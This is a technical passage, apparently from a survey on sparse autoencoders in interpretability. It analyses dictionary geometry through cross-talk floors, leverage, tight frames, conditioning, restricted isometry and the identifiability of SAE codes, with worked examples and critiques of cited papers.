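The peak in sparse probing has another possible explanation. On SynthSAEBench, a higher L0 increased recall, the share of a feature's occurrences that its latent activates on, but reduced precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct. The F1 score combines the two, so it can peak at an intermediate L0 even if the directions are no better there. The steep rise in cosine similarity below the same L0 is separate evidence that the directions get worse, but it comes from a few layers of two small models.

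The reliability of the probing results depends on the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEBench scores vary considerably between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks reliability more directly, using the known features of SynthSAEBench. It trains 35 SAEs, using five methods at seven values of L0, and adds a perfect SAE built from the true features and three damaged ones with random weights or shuffled directions. A benchmark would be a poor guide to the right L0 if it scored the perfect SAE below a trained one or failed to separate the damaged SAEs from the rest.

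## Evenness: how equally the directions share the space

A dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so a weighted sum can't recover every coefficient without error, even if every direction matches a feature exactly. The average error has a lower limit, and how close a dictionary can come to it depends on its evenness, meaning how equally its directions share the space.

### A floor on cross-talk

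A dictionary has $F$ directions $u_1,\dots,u_F$ in $d$ dimensions, with $F>d$, where $F$ is the number of latents (written $n$ in the encoder equations). To read latent $i$ linearly, we choose a weight vector $g_i$ and compute $g_i\cdot x$. One unit of latent $j$ adds $M_{ij}=g_i\cdot u_j$ to the reading. We require $M_{ii}=1$ so that the latent's own contribution is correct. The other entries in row $i$ are cross-talk. Without this requirement, shrinking the weights could make the cross-talk arbitrarily small, but it would shrink the whole reading by the same factor.

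Some cross-talk must remain when there are more directions than dimensions ($F > d$). Perfect readings would make $M$ the identity matrix, which has rank $F$, but the rank of $M$ is at most $d$ because each of its entries is an inner product of vectors with $d$ entries.

To see how much, suppose first that each latent's own direction serves as its weights, $g_i=u_i$. $M$ is then the symmetric table of all inner products. Its eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is $F$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when the $d$ eigenvalues are equal, at $F/d$ each, so

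$$\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; d\left(\frac{F}{d}\right)^2=\frac{F^2}{d}.$$

Subtracting $F$ for the ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $F(F-1)$ remaining entries gives the floor on the mean squared cross-talk:

$$\frac{F^2/d-F}{F(F-1)}=\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}.$$

Borobia and colleagues show that choosing other weights can't lower this floor, because any matrix of rank at most $d$ with ones on its diagonal satisfies the same inequality.

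For three directions in the plane, the floor is $1/4$. Directions 120 degrees apart reach it exactly, because every inner product is $-1/2$ and its square is $1/4$. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the floor is 0.00124. Its square root is 0.035, so one unit of another latent typically changes the reading by about 3.5 percent of a unit. Doubling the number of directions would raise the floor only to 0.00127, because the floor can't exceed $1/d$, which is 0.00130 here.

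The floor limits weighted sums but not an SAE's reconstruction, which was perfect with TopK on the three directions at 120 degrees.

### Leverage

A particular dictionary may be unable to reach the floor, however well we choose the weights. To find its own minimum, we need the frame operator, a $d\times d$ matrix that adds up the contributions of all directions:

$$\Sigma=\sum_{i=1}^{F}u_i u_i^{\top}.$$

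For any vector $v$ of length one, $v^\top\Sigma v=\sum_i (u_i\cdot v)^2$, which measures how much the dictionary as a whole overlaps with $v$. The leverage of direction $i$ is

$$h_i=u_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}u_i .$$

Because of the inverse, leverage is low for a direction in a crowded part of the space and high for one with few others nearby. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, interpret it as the number of dimensions that a direction effectively occupies, somewhere between 0 and 1. If a group of directions spans a plane and all the others are perpendicular to that plane, the group's leverages add up to 2. Over the whole dictionary, they add up to $d$:

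$$\sum_i h_i=\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma^{-1}\sum_i u_iu_i^\top\Big)=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=d .$$

The average leverage is therefore always $d/F$, and dictionaries of the same shape differ only in how they distribute it.

Leverage also determines how accurately a weighted sum can read a latent. With weights $g$, the latent's total squared cross-talk is $g^\top\Sigma g-1$, where the 1 removes its own contribution. The weights that minimise this under the condition $g\cdot u_i=1$ are $g=\Sigma^{-1}u_i/h_i$, and the minimum is

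$$\frac{1}{h_i}-1 .$$

A latent with a leverage of 1 can be read without cross-talk. The minimum cross-talk is 1 at a leverage of $1/2$ and 19 at a leverage of 0.05. Borobia and colleagues point out that the calculation is classical. Engineers use the same formula to make an array of antennas or microphones pick up one source while suppressing the others.

The columns must have length one for leverages to be comparable. In a single dimension, two copies of the same direction each have leverage $1/2$. If we double the length of one copy, its leverage rises to $4/5$ and the other's falls to $1/5$, although both still point the same way.

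Guo and colleagues credit this use of leverage to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which treats a network's dimensions as a limited capacity to divide among features. Elhage and colleagues had used a related measure, feature dimensionality, which is never higher than the leverage. Feature dimensionality corresponds to reading each feature with its own direction, even when other weights would pick up less cross-talk.

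### The ratio to the floor

Adding up the smallest possible cross-talk for every latent gives $\sum_i 1/h_i-F$. Dividing this by $F(F-1)$ gives the mean, and dividing the mean by the floor gives the ratio that Borobia and colleagues derive:

$$R=\frac{1/h_1+\dots+1/h_F-F}{F(F-d)/d}.$$

The leverages add up to $d$, so the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are all equal. Each leverage is then $d/F$, the reciprocals add up to $F^2/d$, and $R=1$. If any two leverages differ, the sum is larger and $R$ exceeds 1, so $R$ depends only on how unequal the leverages are.

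For the three directions at 120 degrees, the frame operator is 1.5 times the identity matrix. Each leverage is $1/1.5=2/3$, and the three reciprocals add up to 4.5. With $F=3$ and $d=2$, the denominator is 1.5, so $R=(4.5-3)/1.5=1$.

For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&-0.25\\-0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

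The leverages are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75. Their reciprocals add up to $14/3$, so $R=\left(\tfrac{14}{3}-3\right)/1.5=\tfrac{10}{9}$. Even with the best weights, this dictionary has 11 percent more cross-talk than the floor. The direction at 45 degrees has the lowest leverage because it lies between the other two.

The best weights for the direction at 0 degrees are $(1,-1/3)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The negative weight lowers the squared cross-talk from the 45-degree direction from $1/2$ to $2/9$ but adds $1/9$ from the 90-degree direction, so the total falls from $1/2$ to $1/3$. If we used each direction as its own weights instead, the mean cross-talk would be $4/3$ of the floor. Borobia and colleagues split this kind of ratio into a dictionary factor and a readout factor. Here the dictionary factor is $10/9$ and the readout factor is $6/5$, so most of the excess comes from the choice of weights.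 $R$ includes only the dictionary factor.

### Tight frames and the Welch bound

The floor comes from *Lower bounds on the maximum cross correlation of signals* (Welch, 1974), which studied communication systems that need sets of signals with little correlation between them. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives the eigenvalue argument used here. The name "Welch bound" refers to two results. The first sets a minimum for the sum of the squared overlaps. The second follows from it and sets a minimum for the largest overlap, equal to the square root of the floor. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) warns that authors confuse the two. The second minimum is much harder to reach because every pair of directions must overlap equally.

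In finite dimensions, a frame is any set of vectors that spans the space. Frame theory began with Duffin and Schaeffer's *A class of nonharmonic Fourier series* (1952), and frame theorists have recently studied neural networks in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026). A frame is tight if it overlaps equally with every direction in the space, so that $\Sigma=(F/d)I$. If its vectors also have length one, every leverage is $d/F$. These frames are exactly the dictionaries that reach the floor when each latent's weights are its own direction.

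In *Finite normalized tight frames*, Benedetto and Fickus (2003) called the sum of all squared overlaps the frame potential and proved that the sets of unit vectors that minimise it are exactly the tight frames. Such frames exist for any number of vectors from $d$ upwards. Every local minimum of the potential is also global, so someone who only wanted an even dictionary could minimise it without getting stuck at a worse solution.

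*Frame potential for finite dimensional Banach spaces* (2018) explains that tight frames are useful in signal processing because they minimise both the average error caused by noise and the error caused by losing one coefficient. This result applies when a signal is described by its inner products with all $F$ vectors. An SAE describes an activation with only a few dozen of its latents, so the advantage doesn't necessarily carry over.

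Tight frames appear in the small networks used to study superposition. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found is one, with five directions sharing two dimensions at a leverage of $2/5$ each. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) brought the frame operator into interpretability and proved that when features use up all the capacity of such a toy model, they divide into groups that each form a tight frame in their own part of the space. Guo and colleagues used the floor to estimate the interference in toy networks with 10,000 equally frequent features, and their predicted losses agreed well with those of the trained networks.

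### Why the lowest leverages matter most

Borobia and colleagues write the excess over the smallest possible sum of reciprocals as

$$\sum_i\frac1{h_i}-\frac{F^2}{d}=\sum_i\frac{(h_i-c)^2}{c^2\,h_i},\qquad c=\frac dF .$$

Each term contains the squared deviation from the average leverage, divided by the latent's leverage, so a latent below the average adds more to the sum than one equally far above it. If the average is 0.05, a latent with leverage 0.01 adds 64, while one with leverage 0.09 adds about 7.

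The spread of the leverages can therefore grow a lot while $R$ stays nearly the same. For example, suppose two dictionaries each have 2,000 directions in 100 dimensions. In the first, half of the directions form a tight frame in 40 dimensions and the other half form one in the remaining 60, so their leverages are 0.04 and 0.06. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.2, and $R$ is 1.044. In the second dictionary, ten directions share five dimensions, with leverages of 0.5, and the other 1,990 share the remaining 95, with leverages of 0.048. The coefficient of variation rises to 0.64, but $R$ is 1.045.

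The ten directions in the second dictionary stand far apart from the rest, which raises the spread but hardly affects how well the others can be read. Borobia and colleagues found a similar pattern in released dictionaries of increasing width and concluded that the coefficient of variation is the wrong summary of linear readability. But anyone looking for a few latents that take up an unusual share of the space would need this coefficient, because those latents barely change $R$.

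### What a ratio near 1 doesn't show

A dictionary can have a ratio close to 1 without any training. Goyal, Vetterli and Thao showed in 1998 that random points on a sphere approach a tight frame as their number grows. Ehler's *Random tight frames* extends this result to more general random vectors. Each random direction overlaps slightly with many others, so the differences between directions largely average out.

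Borobia and colleagues measured this ratio for random dictionaries. With twice as many directions as dimensions, it was 1.0187 in 50 dimensions, 1.0099 in 100, 1.0049 in 200 and 1.0025 in 400. In seven random dictionaries with the shapes of released ones, it was between 1.0000 and 1.0005. A ratio of 1.01 in a released dictionary would therefore not be evidence of careful optimisation, because a random dictionary of the same shape would be more even. This makes a random dictionary of the same shape the useful comparison.

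The ratio also doesn't reveal duplicates if every direction has the same number of copies. Borobia and colleagues give the example of an orthonormal basis (a set of $d$ directions at right angles) repeated several times. With two copies of the basis in the plane, $\Sigma$ is twice the identity matrix, every leverage is $1/2$, and $R=1$. Yet either copy of a direction, with a coefficient of 1, produces the same activation, so no method can tell from the activation which copy was active, whether or not it uses weighted sums.

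The table compares this dictionary with some others in the plane.

| Directions, in degrees | Leverages | Sum of reciprocals | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 120, 240 | 2/3 each | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0, 45, 90 | 3/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 4.67 | 10/9 |
| 0, 0, 90 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 5 | 4/3 |
| 0, 0, 90, 90 | 1/2 each | 8 | 1 |
| 0, 90, 180, 270 | 1/2 each | 8 | 1 |
| 0, 45, 90, 135 | 1/2 each | 8 | 1 |

Duplicating one of two perpendicular directions gives a ratio of $4/3$. Duplicating the other as well brings it back to 1, because the ratio measures unequal crowding and both directions are now equally crowded. Frame theorists therefore treat separation as an additional requirement. The definition in Chen, Hardin and Saff (2020) allows a frame to contain the same vector more than once.

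Leverage is also the same for copies and opposites, because it depends only on squared overlaps. The dictionary with directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees has the same leverages as the duplicated basis, but a ReLU can separate opposite directions if they are rarely active together.

Equal leverage isn't always desirable either. $R$ weights every pair of latents equally, although a latent that is active on one input in a million causes hardly any cross-talk in practice. Guo and colleagues studied toy networks where some features occurred more often than others. In their analysis, the more frequent features occupied more dimensions and received less cross-talk, and the overall loss was lower than with equal frequencies. The calculation is only accurate for small differences in frequency, and in their experiments the most common feature occurred about five times as often as the average. It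 still suggests that unequal leverages can suit the data, so a high ratio isn't necessarily a fault in the dictionary.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee a tight frame. Suppose a dictionary contains two copies of a direction at 0 degrees and two copies of one at 1 degree. All four leverages are $1/2$, so the ratio is 1, but the frame is far from tight because its directions overlap very little with the vertical axis. The best weight vector for the direction at 0 degrees is perpendicular to the direction at 1 degree, so it picks up nothing from it. Because the angle between the two directions is so small, the weight vector must have a length of about 57 to read the right coefficient. An error of 0.01 in the activation can then change the reading by 0.57, and the ratio doesn't measure this sensitivity.

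## Conditioning: whether directions active together can be told apart

An SAE's reconstruction always differs from the activation. The better conditioned the active directions are, the less a small error in the activation can change the coefficients, and the more the coefficients can be trusted despite that error.

Suppose latents 1 and 2 are both active, and their directions have a cosine similarity of $r$, between 0 and 1. Their matrix of inner products, the Gram matrix, is

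$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&r\\r&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $1+r$, for changes that raise both coefficients equally, and $1-r$, for changes that raise one and lower the other by the same amount. A coefficient change of length one moves the reconstruction by $\sqrt{1+r}$ in the first case and $\sqrt{1-r}$ in the second. An error in the activation can therefore produce an error up to $1/\sqrt{1-r}$ times as large in the fitted coefficients. This factor is 1.4 at $r=0.5$ and 10 at $r=0.99$.

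At $r=0.99$ the directions are 8 degrees apart. If the activation is $u_1+u_2$, an error of 0.1 along $u_1-u_2$ changes the best-fitting coefficients from 1 and 1 to 1.71 and 0.29. Their sum is still 2, so we know the total but not how it divides between the two latents. With an error of 0.14 the coefficients become 2 and 0, and latent 2 drops out of the support. The squared error is only 0.5 percent of the activation's squared length, and many SAEs leave several percent of the variance unexplained. We therefore couldn't tell from a low reconstruction error whether one latent or both should be active.

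For more than two active latents, the largest possible factor is $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of all the active directions. Checking each pair separately isn't enough, because directions that are far from parallel can still add up to zero. For example, three directions in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees have pairwise cosine similarities of $-0.5$ and add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In higher dimensions, 41 directions can add up to zero with pairwise cosine similarities of only $-0.025$.

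### Even dictionaries with undetermined codes

Evenness is a property of the whole dictionary, while conditioning depends on which latents are active together. The duplicated basis, for example, is perfectly even, but the activation gives no way to distinguish the two copies of a direction.

Directions at 0, 1 and 90 degrees, by contrast, are uneven, with a ratio of 1.33. But if the latents at 0 and 1 degrees are never active together, and each is active only alongside the one at 90 degrees, a change in the activation changes the coefficients by at most 1.01 times as much.

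The 24 latents spaced around a circle are a larger example. Neighbouring directions are nearly parallel, but with $k=1$ each latent is active alone, so its coefficient is as accurate as the activation. A small error can change which latent is active if the activation lies about midway between two neighbours. This matters little to a person reading the code, because the neighbours represent nearly the same thing, but an entry-by-entry comparison of the two codes would show no overlap.

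### Coherence and restricted isometry

Finding the code for an activation, given the dictionary, is a standard problem in compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse vectors from fewer measurements than they have entries. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) and work by several other researchers apply results from compressed sensing to SAEs. The classical recovery guarantees rest on one of two properties of the dictionary, coherence or restricted isometry (see the survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*).

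Coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions, limits how badly conditioned a set of directions can be, because the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of any $m$ directions lie between $1-(m-1)\mu$ and $1+(m-1)\mu$. Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active latents, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and would decode to zero. That is impossible if $(2k-1)\mu<1$, or equivalently if

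$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

*Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*, an engineering paper on locating signal sources, gives this condition for exact recovery. It adds that, under this condition, minimising the L1 norm finds the same code as minimising the number of nonzero entries.

In an SAE of realistic size, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the guarantee of unique codes covers at most 14 active latents even if the dictionary's coherence is at Welch's lower limit, but SAEs often use 40 or more.

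The restricted isometry property concerns whole sets of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary $D$ (the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ with columns of length one) has the property at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every vector $z$ with at most a given number of non-zero entries. This means that decoding roughly preserves the length of a sparse code. It is the same as requiring every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of every such set to lie between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. For a single pair, $\delta$ is the absolute cosine similarity.

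If the property holds for $2k$ entries with $\delta<1$, an activation has at most one exact code with $k$ latents. If two codes with $k$ latents both reconstruct the activation to within a distance $\varepsilon$, they differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Under stricter limits on $\delta$, efficient methods such as L1 minimisation always find a code close to the right one.

Nobody can check the property directly at this scale, because for $k=40$ and 16,384 latents the definition covers more than $10^{218}$ sets of 80 directions. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proved that no efficient algorithm can test every dictionary unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) reached the same conclusion for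 computing the smallest valid $\delta$, and *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extended it to approximate tests.

These proofs concern the worst case. According to the 2017 paper, the most important open question in the area is how hard the problem is for typical random matrices. Disproving the property can be easy, since one pair of near-duplicate directions is enough, and comparing all pairs among 16,384 directions takes only about 134 million inner products.

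### Checking only the supports that occur

Most of the $10^{218}$ sets never matter, because the SAE never activates those combinations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define an approximate restricted isometry property. Take the codes of two independently drawn inputs and let $S$ be the union of their supports. The dictionary must satisfy

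$$(1-\delta)\|z_S\|^2\le\|D_S z_S\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z_S\|^2$$

for every vector $z_S$ of coefficients on those latents, where $D_S$ contains only their directions. This has to hold for every union that can occur in the data. The definition uses unions because the difference between two codes involves the latents of both.

As a result, near-parallel latents affect the condition even if they are never active together. With directions at 0, 1 and 90 degrees and the supports described above, the union of the two supports contains three directions in a plane, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the condition fails. The 24 latents on the circle also fail it. The condition is stricter than requiring good conditioning on each input, but it excludes cases where training runs can disagree, such as rotated tilings of the same circle.

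The condition also excludes opposite directions if both occur in the data, because it allows coefficients of either sign. A ReLU encoder easily separates them, since its coefficients can't be negative. To avoid such pairs, Nelson and colleagues use the AbsTopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values. A single latent can then represent both directions, with positive coefficients for one and negative coefficients for the other.

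To measure how nearly a dictionary meets the condition on a set $S$, they use the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of its Gram matrix $G_S$:

$$\mathcal R(S)=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}(\lambda_i-1)^2=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|}-1 .$$

This equals the sum of a latent's squared overlaps with the others in $S$, averaged over the latents in $S$. For a pair it is $r^2$. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it averages $79/768$, or about 0.10, which is a useful baseline for measurements on trained SAEs.

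However, the theorem discussed below requires a bound on the worst eigenvalue, which an average can hide. If 80 directions are at right angles except for one pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the measure is 0.02 but $\delta$ is 0.99.

Computing the measure for all pairs of inputs would take too much computation. Nelson and colleagues instead take, for each input, the $2k$ latents with the largest pre-activations in absolute value. Half of these are active, and the other half narrowly missed being selected, so their directions probably overlap strongly with those of the active latents. This shortcut is meant to find difficult sets, though some of them may not be the union of any two inputs' supports.

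### When independent runs must agree

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if two models trained independently on unlimited data have nearly the same directions and codes, after matching up their latents and aligning the signs. This definition is meaningful only if the permitted differences are small. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the older theory assumes a process that generated the data and asks when a method recovers its true factors. Researchers don't know the true factors of a language model, but they can train two SAEs and compare them. Agreement between SAEs is a weaker requirement than recovering the true factors. For example, if L0 is too low, every run may learn the same mixed latents.

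#### A stable dictionary with undetermined codes

Their first theorem shows that a dictionary doesn't always determine the codes, even if every run learns it perfectly. The simplest case has $k=2$ and four directions in a plane. Two lie along the axes, and the other two are $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$, scaled to length one. The activation $(1,1)$ is the sum of the two axis directions, each with a coefficient of 1, and also of the two tilted directions, each with a coefficient of 0.745. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly.

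For any $k \geq 2$, the theorem gives a dictionary of this kind whose directions all lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace. For any continuous encoder that uses at most $k$ latents, the proof gives another with the same reconstructions. The two encoders use different supports on at least one input if some reconstruction has a component in the plane of the tilted directions.

The theorem only requires one such dictionary to exist, so it is much weaker theoretical evidence that SAEs are highly unstable than Nelson and colleagues suggest. With $k=40$, all the directions would lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation space, so the dictionary would reconstruct real activations poorly. The alternative encoder uses the same $k$ latents for every input, leaves all the others dead, and may need negative coefficients. The theorem does show that a stable dictionary alone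 does not guarantee stable codes.

#### When low error is enough

Their second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes. The main assumptions are:

- Both SAEs satisfy the approximate restricted isometry property at some level $\delta<1$.
- For every latent, there are two inputs whose supports share that latent and no other.
- On each support, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region with positive volume in $k$ dimensions. A number $\zeta$ summarises this variation.
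- Activations have length at most $B$, and the reconstruction misses each of them by at most a small distance $\varepsilon$.

With

$$\rho=\left(1+\frac2\alpha\right)\frac{2\sqrt k\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2},$$

each direction in one dictionary lies within a distance of $2\rho$ from its partner in the other. The codes differ by at most

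$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}+\frac{2\sqrt k\,\rho\,(B+\varepsilon)}{1-\delta}.$$

Both bounds go to zero with $\varepsilon$ if everything else stays fixed.

The proof is easiest to picture with $k=2$, where each support spans a plane. The activations that use a given support fill part of its plane, so a second SAE can reconstruct them accurately only if one of its planes is almost the same. Two planes that share a single latent cross in a line along that latent's direction, and the corresponding planes of the second SAE must cross in nearly the same line. The isometry condition prevents the planes from crossing at too shallow an angle, which would leave the line poorly determined. Repeating this argument for every latent matches the two dictionaries, and the condition then allows only one code near each activation.

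The theorem permits extremely little error. It requires $\rho\le\tfrac14\sqrt{1-\delta}$, so for $k=40$ and $\delta=0.5$, $\varepsilon$ can be at most $0.0027\,\zeta$. Since $\zeta$ can't exceed the length of the codes it summarises, the error would have to be below about 0.4 percent of the activation's length, or 0.0015 percent of its squared length. The proof guarantees only a far smaller $\zeta$, because it divides the volume among all supports that the second SAE might use, and 4,096 latents have more than $10^{96}$ supports of size 40. The theorem explains why accuracy and conditioning favour agreement, but it can't guarantee agreement for any SAE in current use.

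Hierarchies of features also violate the second assumption. If a latent for American cities is active on every text about New York, any two supports that contain the New York latent also share the city latent. The assumption can hold if feature absorption keeps the city latent off for New York, but the dictionary is then less faithful. Dead latents violate the assumption too, because they never appear in a support.

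After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. They replaced it with the one given here. Lean has confirmed that the explicit bounds hold if each support has a sufficiently varied batch of codes, but it has not confirmed the step that derives such a batch from the data distribution.

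### What a one-step encoder can't compute

Even with a well-conditioned dictionary, a standard encoder may not find the right code, because it uses the same weights $g$ for latent $i$ no matter which other latents are active. If those latents' coefficients vary freely, computing the coefficient of $i$ exactly requires $g\cdot u_i=1$ and $g\cdot u_j=0$ for every latent $j$ that is ever active alongside $i$.

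No weights can do this if the latent's direction is a combination of the directions that occur with it, as in the earlier example with directions 120 degrees apart. That is likely for a latent that occurs with thousands of others in 768 dimensions. ReLU and TopK don't solve this problem, because they remove unwanted coefficients without correcting the ones they keep.

Replacing a search for the best sparse code with a single pass through an encoder loses accuracy, and researchers call this loss the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) measures the gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear step and a simple nonlinearity must have one, even when compressed sensing could recover the codes.

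Slower methods can reduce the gap without changing the dictionary. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects the direction with the largest inner product with the remaining error, refits all the selected coefficients by least squares, and repeats until it has $k$ latents. Mendoza-Smith cites several studies in which this or a similar method improved the reconstructions of trained SAEs. But each activation needs $k$ rounds of search, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which methods could handle tens of millions of latents.

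Nelson and colleagues use a compromise based on work by Gregor and LeCun from 2010. Their encoder starts from $z^{(0)}=0$ and computes

$$z^{(t)}=\mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\big(Sz^{(t-1)}+W(x-b)\big)$$

five times, where $b$ is the bias. The matrix $S$ (unrelated to the set $S$ above) lets each round correct for cross-talk in the previous estimate. As written, it has an entry for every pair of latents, which would be 17 billion entries for a dictionary of 131,072.

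For example, suppose the activation is $2u_1+2u_2$, the two directions are 120 degrees apart, and we use ordinary TopK with $k=2$, $W=D^\top$ and $S=I-D^\top D$. Both coefficients should be 2. They are 1 after one round, then 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 and 1.94. The error halves each round because the smallest eigenvalue for the active pair is 0.5. If the cosine similarity were 0.99, that eigenvalue would be 0.01 and each round would remove only 1 percent of the error, though a learned matrix might do better. Extra rounds therefore help most when the active directions are already well conditioned.

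### The argument that unstable codes kill latents

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that poor conditioning also causes dead latents in SAEs with an L1 penalty. Such an SAE tries to predict, in one step, the code $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-Dh\|^2+\lambda_1\|h\|_1 .$$

Let $A$ be the set of latents active in that solution and $A^c$ the rest. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, the solution's sensitivity to small changes in $x$ scales as

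$$\|D_{A^c}^\top D_A\|_2\cdot\frac1{\lambda_{\min}(D_A^\top D_A)} .$$

It is high when active directions are nearly linearly dependent, or when inactive directions overlap strongly with active ones. If two directions are 8 degrees apart, rotating the activation by 8 degrees is enough to shift the whole coefficient from one latent to the other.

An encoder needs large weights to follow such a rapid change. Weights that give 1 on $u_1$ and 0 on $u_2$ must have a length of at least $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is about 7 for directions 8 degrees apart. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps the weights too small for this. The encoder then fails to learn the unstable latents, and training pushes their pre-activations below zero. ReLU passes back no gradient there, so the latents stay dead.

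Near-parallel directions do require large weights, but the rest of the argument is unproven. No theorem shows that gradient descent keeps the weights below the required size, and the argument doesn't rule out both latents surviving with some cross-talk. When the active directions are linearly independent, the coefficients of the L1 solution change steeply but continuously with the activation, and finite weights can follow them. Chaudhry and colleagues instead describe the solution as discontinuous.

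The irrepresentability condition, a classical requirement for L1 to select the right support, is that no inactive direction overlaps too much with the active set as a whole. Large dictionaries necessarily violate it if it must hold for every possible support, but not if it only has to hold for typical ones. By a rough calculation, 40 active latents from 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would meet it on most inputs. Whether a trained dictionary typically meets it therefore depends on how strongly its directions overlap, not just on its having more directions than dimensions. Violations of the condition also aren't needed to explain dead latents in TopK SAEs, because a latent that is never selected receives no gradient even if the directions are all well separated.

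Chaudhry and colleagues propose adding $\lambda_2\|h\|^2$ to the loss, which raises every eigenvalue of the relevant matrix by $2\lambda_2$. They prove that an error in the activation can then change the ideal code by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the size of the error. They used $\lambda_2=10^{-4}$ for Llama 3.1 8B, which makes this limit about 35. For a single active pair, the guarantee therefore improves only if the directions are less than about 2 degrees apart.

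## Do L0 and TopK objectives aim at evenness? The argument and the measurements

Borobia and colleagues measured 40 published matrices and found every one of them less even than a set of random directions. They conclude that sparse reconstruction and equal leverage are different goals, and that "the two objectives are not aligned". This could mean any of four things, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

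1. The objective has no term for evenness.
2. A dictionary can minimise the objective without being even.
3. The dictionaries that training produces are in fact uneven.
4. Their unevenness makes them worse to read.

### What follows from the objective alone

The first claim holds for every objective in common use, because only the reconstruction error trains the directions, and leverage doesn't appear in it. But this alone proves little, because training could still produce evenness if that lowers the error. SAEs learn latents for French text this way, although the objective has no term for French.

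The dictionary with directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees establishes the second claim. It reconstructs matching inputs perfectly with one active latent, although its ratio to the cross-talk floor is 10/9.

Training can also turn perfectly even features into an uneven dictionary. Suppose the features are French text and a mention of a dog, each with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles in two dimensions, which is as even as a pair can be. Some texts contain one feature and some contain both. An SAE with three latents and $k=1$ needs directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees to bring the error to zero, because it can use only one latent per text and so needs a separate latent for texts with both features. This dictionary's ratio is again 10/9. With $k=2$, the two original directions would be enough.

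The reconstruction error favours neither equal nor unequal leverages in itself, since the leverages of the best dictionary depend on the data. These examples therefore don't show that the objective works against evenness. An objective that did would make the leverages unequal even for evenly spread inputs, but those inputs favour an even dictionary. Only measurements can show how even the leverages are for real activations.

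### Which matrices Borobia and colleagues measured

Borobia and colleagues scaled every column of each matrix to length one, computed the leverages, and used them to calculate the ratio of the smallest possible cross-talk to the floor. Because the method needs only the matrix, they ran no language model and collected no activations, and each matrix took seconds.

The scaling is essential because column lengths affect leverage. In a random dictionary of 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions, shrinking one column to 1 percent of its length would raise the ratio from about 1 to about 1.3 without changing any direction. That increase is larger than the excess of any matrix in the study.

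They compared each matrix with a random one of the same shape, whose columns they drew from a Gaussian distribution and scaled to length one. One random matrix per shape was enough, because at these sizes the leverages of random directions barely differ.

According to the paper's abstract, only 24 of the 40 matrices are SAE decoders, although the introduction calls all 40 published SAEs. The other 16 are down-projection matrices from LFM2.5-350M, a small language model that mixes convolution and attention layers. Each layer has a block called an MLP, and its down-projection turns the outputs of 4,608 neurons into a vector with 1,024 entries. The columns of these matrices are directions too, but the model learned them while training to predict text rather than to reconstruct activations with few active units, so they can't be evidence about an SAE objective.

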